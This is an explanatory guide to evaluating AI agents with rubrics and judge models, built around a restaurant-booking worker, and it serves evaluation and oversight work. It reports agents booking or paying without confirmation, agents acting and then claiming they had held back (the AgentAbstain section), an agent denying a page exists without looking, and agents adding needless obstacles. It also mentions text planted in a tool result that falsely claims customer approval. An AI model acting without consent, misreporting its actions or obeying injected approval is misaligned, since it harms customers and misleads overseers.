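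Longer scales are difficult even for people to apply. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the language models' developers tried to describe five levels for each quality they graded. Some levels were so fine that expert humans struggled to apply them, so the developers used pass/fail for those criteria instead. TraceDance's rubrics run from 0 to 5, and the people who checked them complained mainly that the boundaries between neighbouring scores were unclear.

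A score of 3 for confirmation is hard to interpret, since the customer either said yes to the booking or didn't. A scale is easier to justify for tone, which comes in degrees, provided someone can describe each level well enough for two people to use it the same way.

### Averages and must-pass checks

The worker committed Dana to a £60 deposit without asking. Suppose the company uses a 1-to-5 scale, and the judge gives the worker 1 for confirmation, 5 for grounding and 5 for tone. The average is (1 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 3.7, which makes the run look decent despite the unapproved deposit.

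Weights help less than one might expect. Foundry's 1-to-5 rubrics multiply each score s by a weight w. The worked examples in Microsoft's documentation fit this formula:

score = Σ(w × s) / (5 × Σw)

By default, a run passes if it scores 0.5 or above. In the sample restaurant rubric, confirming the details is part of a criterion with a weight of 2, out of a total weight of 31. A run that scores 1 on that criterion and 5 on all the others gets (29 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 155, or about 0.95. That is slightly higher than the 0.94 that Microsoft's example of a good run scores.

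Raising the weight doesn't solve this. When every other score is 5, a score of 1 pulls the run below 0.5 only if its criterion carries more than 62.5% of the total weight, which leaves the other criteria with little effect on the result.

Pass/fail verdicts alone don't solve the problem, because software can average them too. IBM's tool for testing agents judges each criterion separately as a pass or a fail and reports the average as the overall score. Dana's run passes three of the five criteria that apply, so it would score 0.6.

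A must-pass check keeps a high total from hiding a serious failure, because a run that fails the check fails overall, whatever the other verdicts are. Labeling a criterion "mandatory" isn't enough if the score is still a sum. ResearchRubrics gives its criteria weights from −5 to 5 and calls those at either end mandatory, but adds them to the same weighted total as the rest. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean a dangerous gap or just a lack of polish.

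In *Evaluate AI Agents in Microsoft Foundry with Quality, Safety, and Task-Level Rubrics*, Microsoft (2026) calls the problem "compensation masking". Foundry now lets developers score quality either with the existing 1-to-5 ratings, which can be weighted, or with a pass/fail checklist on which every applicable check must pass. The checklist is the better choice for a booking worker.

Foundry sensibly skips criteria that don't apply, but this can also hide a fault. If the judge wrongly marks confirmation as not applicable to Dana's run, the average score rises from 3.7 to 5, and a checklist would lose its most important check. Foundry has a setting that makes the judge score a criterion every time, but that wouldn't work for confirmation because many conversations contain no booking. The restaurant rubric avoids most of the risk by tying confirmation to a write action, which ordinary code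 can find in the log.

Foundry also has a separate safety evaluator, still in preview, that scores independently whether the agent did something forbidden, such as revealing another customer's personal data, and whether it refused something it should have done, such as making a legitimate booking. If a company measured only forbidden behaviour, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. The restaurant rubric therefore includes "needless obstacles" beside privacy. This criterion also penalises an agent for asking Dana to confirm the same table three times, which would satisfy the confirmation criterion.

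A rubric should have few must-pass checks, because their false alarms add up. If each of five checks wrongly fails 4% of sound runs, and the errors are independent, then 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, of sound runs will fail at least one. For the restaurant, confirmation, matching details, retries, grounding and privacy are worth the added false alarms, because a mistake in these areas can cost a customer money or expose personal details. Most runs won't involve all five checks. The manager can track separate weekly pass rates for tone and needless obstacles.

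### Why the criteria will change

Even a careful first version of the rubric will need revising. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals build automatic checks for a model that picked out named entities in tweets. Software suggested criteria, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their minds about the criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

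Some participants added criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, while others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two people at first failed any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. One of them admitted to marking some outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

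Two other participants both wanted no hashtags among the extracted entities, but discovered that they meant different things by this rule. Given #Nike, one wanted the model to extract nothing, and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the # character and so matched only the second view. A borderline example would have shown them the difference immediately.

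The software in that study used GPT-4, which is long out of date, but the drift came from the people using it. That drift is why the procedure above puts reading logs before writing criteria. One participant who had chosen the criteria before grading anything said that everyone should be required to look at 20 or more examples first.

Drift can clarify a rule or change it. A reviewer who reads fifty logs in which the worker states the time but forgets the deposit may come to see the omission as normal, but the restaurant's manager should decide whether it is acceptable. Microsoft's *Create and manage evaluation rubrics in Copilot Studio Kit* advises writing down the reason behind each standard, which makes it easier to notice when a revision abandons that reason. When a criterion changes, someone has to relabel the old logs, or the judge will be tested against the old rule.

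Having a model revise the rubric can make the scoring worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their criteria with qualifiers and examples, macro F1 on pass/fail verdicts dropped by 19 to 22 points. Short examples written by people raised it by 1 to 3 points.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a more limited revision. They ran five judge models on the same items, found the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify only those parts. Claude was told not to add requirements and saw no human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the judges then rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and ordinary chat, neither kind of agreement met the preset standard for improvement.

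When Han and Kim had the same model rewrite the whole rubric at once, agreement with people didn't detectably change there either. The ban on new requirements may explain why this did much less harm than the rewriting in ResearchRubrics, though the models and tasks also differed. Judges may agree on a reading that no customer or manager would share, so step 5 has to use the human labels from step 4.

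People may disagree about those labels. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* found that judges generally matched people better on items where all three human annotators agreed. If two managers can't agree on whether "go on then" counts as accepting a deposit, they should settle that before counting the judge's score as an error.

The rubric should be retested after every edit, even one that only tidies the wording. *Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim) cites earlier work on judges that screen for unsafe output, in which changes of style alone shifted the miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. A company should therefore record the rubric version with every verdict. Otherwise, if fail verdicts double, nobody will know whether the agent got worse or someone rephrased a criterion.

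## Judging whether the agent confirmed before acting

The confirmation criterion is a rule about the order of events. If the worker states the details of a write action on log line d, the user says yes to them on line y and the worker makes the call on line w, the action passes only if

d < y < w

and nothing material changes between d and w. A detail is material if it could affect the customer's answer. For a restaurant booking, that means the date, the time, the party size, the deposit and the cancellation terms.

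Dana's run has a w in line 4 but no d or y before it, because the worker didn't check the time or the £60 deposit with Dana. Line 5 gives the time, but even an accurate summary doesn't count as confirmation if it comes after the booking, because by then Dana can only ask the restaurant to undo it.

A judge can easily overlook the deposit. `create_booking` takes a date, a time and a party size, and a worker could read all three back to Dana, get a yes and still commit Dana to an unexpected £60 deposit. The deposit appears only in the policy the worker retrieved in line 3. The criterion should therefore require the judge to look for material details in the retrieved policy as well as in the arguments of the call.

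In a correct run, the worker would offer both slots, mention the £60 deposit and the 24-hour limit on free cancellation, and ask which slot Dana wanted. Dana might reply "the later one, please", and the worker would book 19:30. That reply counts as confirmation even without the word "yes", because it picks one of two fully described bookings.

The airline policy in τ-bench similarly requires the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before it uses any tool that changes a reservation, according to the summary in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026).

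*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tests voice agents on simulated phone calls and lists skipped confirmations among the faults that can go unnoticed when the end state is correct. Of the three measures in its accuracy score, only "faithfulness" covers whether the agent followed its policy. A judge model rates several aspects of faithfulness from 1 to 3, and the lowest rating becomes the faithfulness score. A 1 means a violation with a material effect on the user. A 2 means a minor or ambiguous problem, and a conversation with a 2 still passes.

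An undisclosed £60 deposit should get a 1 on that scale, but a skipped confirmation could still pass if the judge considered it minor. A separate pass/fail criterion for confirmation avoids this ambiguity. Across the 12 systems that Bogavelli and colleagues tested, 56.4% of conversations passed, and only 24.4% got a 3.

### Why outcome checks miss this fault

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent can skip confirmation in τ-bench and still get full marks. Palumbo and colleagues saw this happen in two τ²-bench runs, where the agent changed an address without first getting confirmation and still received full reward. They noticed these runs while auditing logs for breaches of two other rules, which the benchmark doesn't score directly. One requires the agent to identify the customer before it looks up products, and the other forbids changing an order's address after changing its items.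 The audit covered 1,368 runs, in which Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the 114 retail tasks four times.

Those two runs don't establish how often confirmations were missing. The audit counted breaches of the other two rules, and nobody reports having searched all 1,368 logs for missing confirmations, so there may be more cases.

Runs in which software checked for a yes before each write action give a better estimate of how often agents act without confirmation. Palumbo and colleagues repeated the 1,368 retail runs with their monitor, FORGE, which tests each tool call against written rules. It stopped 27 calls for lack of confirmation, or about 2 per 100 runs. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a similar monitor on five Qwen models, most of them small. On the same retail tasks, it stopped 143 calls in 1,140 runs, or about 12.5 per 100. The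 weaker models probably explain much of the difference, but the monitors also recognised a yes in different ways, and a blocked call was counted again each time the agent repeated it.

Some outcome checks even penalise an agent for asking. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) ranks models on how well they use tools. The user in its multi-turn tests follows a fixed script, so a model that stops to ask a question gets no answer and fails the turn. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found that 322 of the 734 reference turns in BFCL's base category take a destructive action, such as deleting a file or paying for a flight, all without asking for confirmation first.

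Once the scripted user could answer questions, Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, but few of its questions asked for permission. Only 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls came after the user said yes. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 with every such call confirmed. The models were not instructed to confirm, so these figures measure their default behavior. BFCL's users also state every value in their requests, so they may have already given enough consent for some of the "unconfirmed" calls.

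### Hard cases

Whether a detailed request counts as consent depends on the company's policy. Under FORGE's rules for personal-assistant tasks, such as banking and travel, a request counts as consent to an action if the user asked for that kind of effect on that target. The user can identify the target indirectly. For example, if the user asks to delete the largest file, the software uses the file listing to find it and allows only that deletion.

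A restaurant could apply the same principle and let one message serve as both d and y, provided it contains every material detail. "Book us six for 19:30 on Friday, I know it's £60 and that I have until Thursday evening to cancel" would pass. Dana's actual request fails on the time and the deposit. Few customers know the terms well enough to write such a message, so the exception will mostly apply to small tables with no deposit. The restaurant rubric's pass condition doesn't include this exception, so the company should add it as a borderline example if it wants the judge to apply it.

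One yes can cover several actions if the worker described all of them. If the worker proposes cancelling Dana's Thursday table and booking Friday at 19:30 with a £60 deposit, "yes, both" confirms both calls. A yes to the cancellation alone doesn't confirm the booking.

FORGE's airline rules are too loose here because they accept a yes from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even if it concerned a different reservation. Its retail rules accept an earlier yes only if the agent's proposal matches the call's arguments and concerns the same order. The restaurant should follow the retail rules. LeanGuard also lets each confirmation count only once, so if `create_booking` times out and the worker repeats the call, Dana's yes to the first booking can't authorise a second.

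The meaning of a vague "sure" depends on the question before it. It is a yes to "Shall I book 19:30, with a £60 deposit and free cancellation until 24 hours before?", but if the question was "Would you like 18:30 or 19:30?", it chooses neither time and the agent has to ask again. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a script gave the same short approval whenever an agent stopped to ask something. The agent went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only 65% of the questions that offered an alternative and a third of those about timing, mostly because a yes didn't answer them.

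A "sure" in reply to a closing pleasantry is riskier to treat as confirmation. In an early trial by Kovalenko and Redchych, the scripted user said yes to offers of further help, such as an invitation to add more notes. Qwen3-8B received 21 of these answers and treated them as permission for work the user hadn't requested. If a worker ends with "Anything else I can do?" and Dana says "sure, thanks", the judge shouldn't count that as consent to the next write action.

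A confirmation stops being valid when a material detail changes. Suppose Dana agrees to 19:30, another customer takes the last table, and the worker books 19:45 instead. The action fails because Dana agreed to a different booking, even though the worker booked after getting a yes. Moving Dana from table 4 to table 9 would not normally be a material change. LeanGuard applies a strict version of this rule, tying each confirmation to the action, its arguments, the details shown to the user and the relevant state of the database.

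Customers also change details as they agree to them. If Dana says "yes, but make it seven", the deposit rises from £60 to £70. If the worker quoted £10 a head, it can go ahead, because Dana already knows what another guest costs. If it quoted only the £60 total, it should state the new total first.

Consent from an earlier session is the hardest case to settle in general. Palumbo and colleagues tested a strict rule on a group of agents that assess drug side effects. Under it, one agent needs approval before it queries a government database, and that approval expires whenever another agent hands it a new task. FORGE, which enforced the rule, blocked 40 queries that lacked fresh approval across 15 runs. The agents obtained approval each time and all 15 runs reached the right answer, though the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4. Because the approval came from a tool, the experiment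 can't show how customers would react to being asked repeatedly.

In one of its policies, LeanGuard instead makes confirmation of a sensitive action expire after ten minutes. A time limit suits a restaurant better. If the connection drops just after Dana says yes and the chat resumes two minutes later, her yes should still count, as long as the judge's log includes the first session, but a yes from last month should not. A standing preference, such as "always give me the later slot", can confirm the time but not this Friday's deposit.

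### What code can check and what needs a language model

Code can check the order of events, but it can't reliably recognise a yes in a customer's own words. CAREFUL-Bench nevertheless uses no judge model. Its code counts a destructive call as confirmed if the user said yes earlier in the same turn, which works because the scripted user always says yes in the same words. Recognising the agent's questions was harder. An earlier detector treated any sentence containing "should" as a question, including a remark that a file should arrive shortly. The current one looks for a question mark or a phrase such as "please confirm". When Kovalenko and Redchych tried checking only the last sentence of each message, the number of turns in which the detector found a question from Haiku fell from 143 to 16, because Haiku usually adds another sentence after its question. Real customers vary their wording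 even more, and any list of phrases will miss some of the ways they say yes, such as "go on then".

FORGE's retail rule is short. In simplified form, it reads:

```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a), IsWriteTool(a),
           not UserConfirmed(), not PreservedConfirmation(a).
```

The rule blocks call *a* if *a* is a write action and the user has neither just confirmed it nor given an earlier yes that still applies. Software can evaluate the rule in under a millisecond and gets the same result every time. But `UserConfirmed` has to detect a yes in ordinary conversation, and an error there makes the rule return the same wrong result every time.

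LeanGuard has the same weak point. Sankar and colleagues proved that it lets a call through only if the written policy allows it. But the proof starts from a record that the user confirmed a particular action, and it doesn't cover how that record is made from the conversation. In the τ²-bench experiments a language model created the records, and some were wrong, including one approval that left out the customer's payment limit. Sankar and colleagues also replayed logs from runs without LeanGuard, but they couldn't check consent in those logs, which had no such records.

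A judge model can read the conversation directly, but its verdicts may differ from the records. Sankar and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B check the calls LeanGuard had allowed for policy breaches. In 71 cases, the judge disputed the user's consent even though LeanGuard had a matching confirmation on record. Their audit found both judge errors and faulty records, so the 71 disputes aren't a count of judge errors.

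In another 18 cases, the judge objected to missing consent for actions that LeanGuard's policy let the agent take without it. To prevent this, the company should decide in advance which actions need consent. That takes some judgment. CAREFUL-Bench's two human and two model annotators all agreed on whether an action was destructive for only 38 of 49 write functions. They disagreed, for example, on whether filing a support ticket affects other people.

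For the restaurant, code and the judge model could divide the work as follows:

1. Code finds every call in the log that needs a yes. If there are none, the criterion doesn't apply.
2. For each call, the judge model finds the message that states the details and the reply that accepts them. It returns their line numbers and the date, time, party size and deposit that the customer agreed to.
3. Code checks that the worker sent the first message, that the customer sent the second, and that both came before the call in the right order.
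4. Code compares the agreed date, time and party size with the arguments of the call, and the agreed deposit with the policy.

The judge model can still misread a reply in step 2, but it can no longer pass a run in which approval came after the action. Step 3 also stops it from accepting consent from the wrong source. In one of LeanGuard's examples, text planted in a tool result claims that the customer has already approved a charge. The same check stops the judge from counting feedback from a revision loop as consent, provided the log labels where the feedback came from.

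The company can avoid step 2 for many bookings by showing the customer a summary with a "Confirm" button. The software then logs exactly what the screen showed and when the customer pressed the button, and code can check the rest. Bookings made entirely by text message would still need the judge model.

### Agents that act and then claim to have refused

A judge that reads only the agent's messages can miss an action the agent took but denies. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should carry out one task in each pair but not the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradictory instruction. Code checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and a judge model reads its final reply.

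In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have refused or asked (115 runs across 17 models), they acted and then claimed to have held back. On tasks that involved changing something, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. A judge that saw only the final reply would have passed all 115 runs. The combined check caught 98. The other 17 were on tasks that asked only for information, where Liu and colleagues used the judge alone.

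At a restaurant, for example, the worker might call `create_booking` and then write that nothing is booked yet, offer 19:30 with a £60 deposit and ask whether to go ahead. Dana says yes. The worker made the booking before Dana agreed to it, although the messages make it look confirmed. If the worker now books again, Dana has two tables. The judge should therefore take the time of the action from the tool call, never from the worker's account of it.

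### Asking too often

The restaurant rubric counts repeated requests for confirmation as needless obstacles. DelegationBench measures both acting without permission and asking unnecessarily. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally tested ten models five times on each scenario and compared their choices with the majority view of three computer-science students. The table shows five of the models.

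| Model | Acted when most annotators wouldn't | Held back when most annotators would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differ much more in how readily they act than in how often they hold back unnecessarily. But the students agreed only moderately with one another, and customers might disagree with them about when an agent should confirm before acting.

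Models also asked for confirmation less often when they had to do the work themselves. On 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally gave them tools and a task instead of an action to assess. All ten models asked less often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear. Still, a company that wants to know how often its agent asks should look at logs of real work rather than the agent's answers to hypothetical questions.

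Clear rules help with both faults. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested had a balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%, and their six errors were all unnecessary questions. Those cases were short, however, and in longer conversations the τ²-bench agents sometimes broke a written rule about confirmation. A restaurant should tell its worker exactly which actions need confirmation, but it still needs the judge to check that the worker follows the rules.

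DelegationBench also suggests a way to test that judge. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked only for certain words and phrases, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one important respect, such as whether the user can undo the action, and the rule changed its answer in only 9 of them. A confirmation judge could likewise do well by passing any log that contains a "yes". To check for this, the company can give the judge two copies of a log that differ only in whether Dana's yes comes before or after the booking. The judge should pass only the copy in which the yes comes first.

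## Judging whether statements are grounded

A statement can be true or false whether or not it is grounded in what the worker retrieved or heard from the customer.

Suppose the restaurant now requires 48 hours' notice for a free cancellation, but its policy page still says 24. The worker reads the page and tells Dana that she can cancel for free with 24 hours' notice. This statement is false but grounded, and the judge should pass it because the worker reported its source accurately and the restaurant is responsible for fixing the page.

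Suppose Dana asks whether the restaurant has step-free access, and the worker answers yes without looking anything up. The answer happens to be right, perhaps because the restaurant's website was in the model's training data. The judge should still fail it as ungrounded, because the next answer from memory may be wrong and will look the same in the log.

In its tests of judges, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) counts a true claim as unsupported if the supplied document doesn't support it. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to tool calls. If the user never supplied an argument, explicitly or implicitly, the worker's guess is ungrounded even when it is correct.

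The judge may also pass a statement because it matches the judge's training data, without finding support for it in the log. This is one reason to require the judge to cite the log lines it relied on.

### Checking a message claim by claim

The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the message into single claims.
2. For each claim, find the log lines that bear on it.
3. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported.
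4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

For the first step, *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) has sensible rules for the model that splits text into claims. Each claim should make one specific assertion and stand on its own, with pronouns replaced by what they refer to. The model skips hedges and framing, so "we look forward to seeing you" produces no claim.

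Line 5 of Dana's log contains three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dana has a table booked. | Line 4: the `create_booking` call succeeded | Supported |
| The booking is for Friday at 7:30. | Line 4: the arguments of the call | Supported |
| Dana can cancel free at any time. | Line 3: free cancellation ends 24 hours before | Contradicted |

The score is 2/3, or 0.67. If the message had also promised a window table, that claim would be unsupported, because no line mentions windows. Contradicted and unsupported claims both fail the criterion. The worker should correct a contradicted claim, but it can look up an unsupported one or leave it out.

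The supporting line has to come before the message and shouldn't be one of the worker's own messages. Otherwise the false promise in line 5 would count as evidence for the same promise on the next turn.

*Programmatic Evaluators*, documentation for the data-labeling tool Potato, describes a working version of the method. The check records a verdict for every claim, so a reviewer can correct one verdict without regrading the whole answer. According to the documentation, the default output limit of 100 tokens can cut off the list of claims, in which case the check returns no score.

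Missing evidence is harder to notice than a missing score. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* rescored its claims because the first pass had truncated the passages behind 128 of the 132 cited claims from one system. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, assembles the judge's evidence from a list of retrieval tools, and an early version of the list lacked two tools that were added after it was written. If a restaurant adds an allergen lookup to its agent but forgets to update such a list, every correct statement about allergens will look unsupported to the judge.

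### Why 0.67 is a poor summary

If Dana believes the failed claim in her message and cancels on Friday afternoon, she may lose the £60 deposit. A message that gave the right terms but wrongly promised live music would also score 0.67.

The score also depends on how the judge splits the message and how many supported claims the message contains, even if the false promise stays the same. If the judge treats "Friday" and "7:30" as separate claims, the score rises to 3/4. If the worker also adds the party size and the restaurant's correct address, and the log supports both, the score rises to 5/6.

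A judge may also be least reliable on the most important claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had six models check 1,913 claims from answers about misleading information on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and the overall scores obscured the gap.

For these reasons, the restaurant rubric passes a message on grounding only if the log supports every fact in it. The fraction of supported claims is still useful for comparing two versions of a worker over many runs, as long as the company decides how to combine the messages. *MuninAI* averages over answers, so an answer with three claims counts as much as one with twenty. Suppose one message has twenty claims, all supported, and the other is Dana's, with two of its three claims supported. Pooling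 all the claims gives 22/23, or about 0.96, while averaging the two messages' scores gives 0.83.

### What the message leaves out

The deposit isn't in the table of claims because the worker didn't mention it in line 5. The method checks only the claims the worker wrote, so it misses omissions. If the worker deleted its false promise, the message would score 2/2, but Dana still wouldn't know about the £60.

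In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) had four small models write replies from tool results and used other models to find the faults. Omission was the most common fault, with 32.7% of the 2,155 faulty replies leaving out something the user's question required. Larger models may produce a different mix of faults.

On the main test set, where most of the faults were inserted deliberately, three general-purpose judges given no examples detected omissions and contradictions less well than unsupported additions. Their F1 scores were 0.38 to 0.58 for omissions, about 0.55 for contradictions and 0.68 to 0.71 for unsupported additions. A small model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.93 on omissions, so a judge can learn to recognise them, at least in data similar to its training data.

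To find an omission, the judge has to start from the retrieved policy, pick out what the customer needs to know and look for each item in the message. The confirmation criterion already does this for bookings, but it doesn't apply if Dana only asks what booking for six involves. A company whose worker answers many such questions should add a criterion that lists the required facts, in this case the deposit and the cancellation limit.

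Ivanov and colleagues also count offers of help that no available tool can deliver, such as "I'll text you a reminder on Friday". These made up 23.3% of the faulty replies. The judge needs a list of the worker's tools alongside the log to catch them.

### A judge without the log

An answer can read well even though the agent never opened the document it depends on. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example from a simulated company. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared on 2 March and, if not, which process step someone had missed. It answered that there was no such page, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it.

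Flynt gave the answer to two judges. ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85 and Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.9. Both received only the question and the agent's written reply, with no log, no retrieved documents and no correct answer for comparison. Kimi credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki software), but had no way to verify that the agent had done so.

Flynt argues that the design of judge-model evaluation prevents it from detecting this kind of failure. The case supports that claim only for judges that don't see the log. A judge with the log could have looked for the page among the retrieved documents, but Flynt didn't test one. The case is also a single example, so we can't estimate from it how often judges make this mistake.

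GroundEval itself uses code to compare the log with a list of places the agent should have searched. The 0.000 that Flynt's abstract contrasts with the judges' scores is only the score for the answer, which was wrong. The search scored 0.273, and the run as a whole scored 0.191, with the answer weighted at 0.3 and the search at 0.7.

Even with the log, a judge needs to take special care with claims that something doesn't exist. "We have nothing at seven" is grounded only if the worker's search covered seven o'clock. Dana's log supports it, because the search returned 18:30 and 19:30 and nothing between them. The log wouldn't support "we have nothing all weekend". The judge should therefore compare what the search covered with what the claim covers, because an empty result alone isn't enough.

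### A code check and a judge on the same logs

Elkoussy and Perez, whose checker for the order of tool calls also blocked calls in the earlier experiment, tested grounding on finished logs. Three models had to say where certain functions and classes are defined in 16 open-source Python projects, using one tool that listed a folder's contents and another that opened a file. Two methods then judged whether the answer in each of the 1,917 usable logs was grounded.

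The first check was a piece of code that extracted the file paths, function names and other identifiers from the answer and looked for each of them in the files the agent had opened. A path that the agent had seen only in a folder listing didn't count. An answer with no identifiers passed, so a refusal counted as grounded.

The second was a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It read the question, the log and the answer, and decided whether the tool results supported every factual claim. Folder listings counted as evidence here. The judge voted five times on each log, and the majority vote determined the result.

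The code called 20.9% of the answers grounded and the judge called 6.4% grounded. They agreed on 77.6% of the logs, but most of that is what chance would produce when both methods usually answer "not grounded":

pₑ = 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754

κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

The same percentages also give the approximate number of logs in each group:

| | Judge: grounded | Judge: not grounded | Total |
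|---|---|---|---|
| Code: grounded | 47 | 354 | 401 |
| Code: not grounded | 76 | 1,440 | 1,516 |
| Total | 123 | 1,794 | 1,917 |

About 76 of the judge's 123 acceptances failed the code's test, which contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats passing that test as necessary but not sufficient. The different treatment of folder listings may explain some of these acceptances.

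The 354 answers that only the code accepted probably include many refusals. Others follow a pattern that Elkoussy and Perez found in the logs of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B. The agent opened a file and named it as the answer, although the function was somewhere else. The code accepted the answer because the path was among the opened files, but a careful judge should reject it because nothing in the file supported it.

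Nobody labelled these logs for grounding by hand, so we can't tell which method was more accurate. But the kappa between them was only 0.09, so a company can't swap one for the other and expect the same results.

Counting refusals as grounded also distorted a second result. When Elkoussy and Perez told the agents to answer only from files they had opened and otherwise refuse, the share of answers the code counted as grounded rose for all three models. For Qwen3.5-397B, 91.7% of those grounded answers were refusals. The judge should therefore mark grounding "not applicable" when a message makes no factual claims, and assess the refusal under the criterion on needless obstacles.

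Elkoussy and Perez also ran the judge without the log, but asked it whether each answer was correct instead of whether it was grounded. It was right about 62.8% of the answers that agents gave under the ordinary instructions. Of the Qwen3.5-9B answers it marked correct, 11.5% were correct, barely more than the 10.9% of all that model's answers. Because both the question and the evidence changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the log helps.

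### How accurately models check claims

Most tests of grounding are simpler than reading an agent's log. A person labels a claim as supported or unsupported by a document, and the model has to reproduce the label. LLM-AggreFact, released in 2024, combines eleven such datasets and has 29,320 test claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best systems had a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% on these claims in November 2026, compared with 50% for guessing. One of those systems is Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines the readings of three models.

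Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. The table compares general-purpose models with decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and write no text.

| Judge | Type | Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | General | 2,675 replies | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| Perplexity Decider | Decision | Same replies | 31.5% | 3.2% |
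| GPT-6 Astra | General | 495 claims | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Jev | Decision | Same claims | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| Unnamed frontier model | General | 2,992 claims | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| Unnamed "Reader A" | Decision | Same claims | 32.2% | 10.5% |

The first two rows come from Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. Both models had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. The next two rows come from Do Rosario and Atef, who don't state the false-alarm rates but give enough figures to calculate them. GPT-6 Astra labelled 246 of the 495 claims as supported, and 28 of those were unsupported. It therefore accepted 218 of the 297 supported claims and rejected the other 79, a false-alarm rate of 26.6%. The last two rows come from Hobbs and Hinson, who average over the eleven datasets.

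The two GPT-6 models make mostly false alarms, while the decision models tend towards misses. The unnamed frontier model makes both mistakes about equally often. The instructions may partly explain this. Do Rosario and Atef told both judges to reject a claim if any materially important part was missing from the document, which encourages strictness.

Other work also finds that automatic checkers reject too many claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators reviewed the verdicts of one such checker, VeriScore, on 300 sampled claims. Where they reached a consensus, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that language models choose "not enough information" too often on informal and scientific material. It also traces most of the failures it examined to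 problems with the human labels, so some of the false alarms in the table may be correct verdicts.

False alarms matter more when most of the worker's claims are supported. Suppose 5% of its claims are unsupported, and a judge with GPT-6 Astra's error rates checks 1,000 claims. The judge catches 43 of the 50 unsupported claims but wrongly fails about 253 of the 950 supported ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. A two-sentence booking policy should be easier to check against than the benchmark's documents, but the company has to test this on its own logs.

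Misses are a particular problem when a message is mostly right. One of the eleven datasets pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences, and 57 of the summaries are unsupported. Reader A judged each summary as a whole and caught 21 of the 57. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33. The system got 15 summaries right that Reader A got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time. Dana's message has the same structure, with a correct day and time followed by a false promise.

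Checking the parts separately can also make a judge too strict. On claims from Wikipedia, the same system accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while Reader A accepted 88%. The system's wrong rejections often came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or objecting to a trivial missing detail. Across the whole test, a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. The restaurant rubric's borderline example for grounding guards against this strictness.

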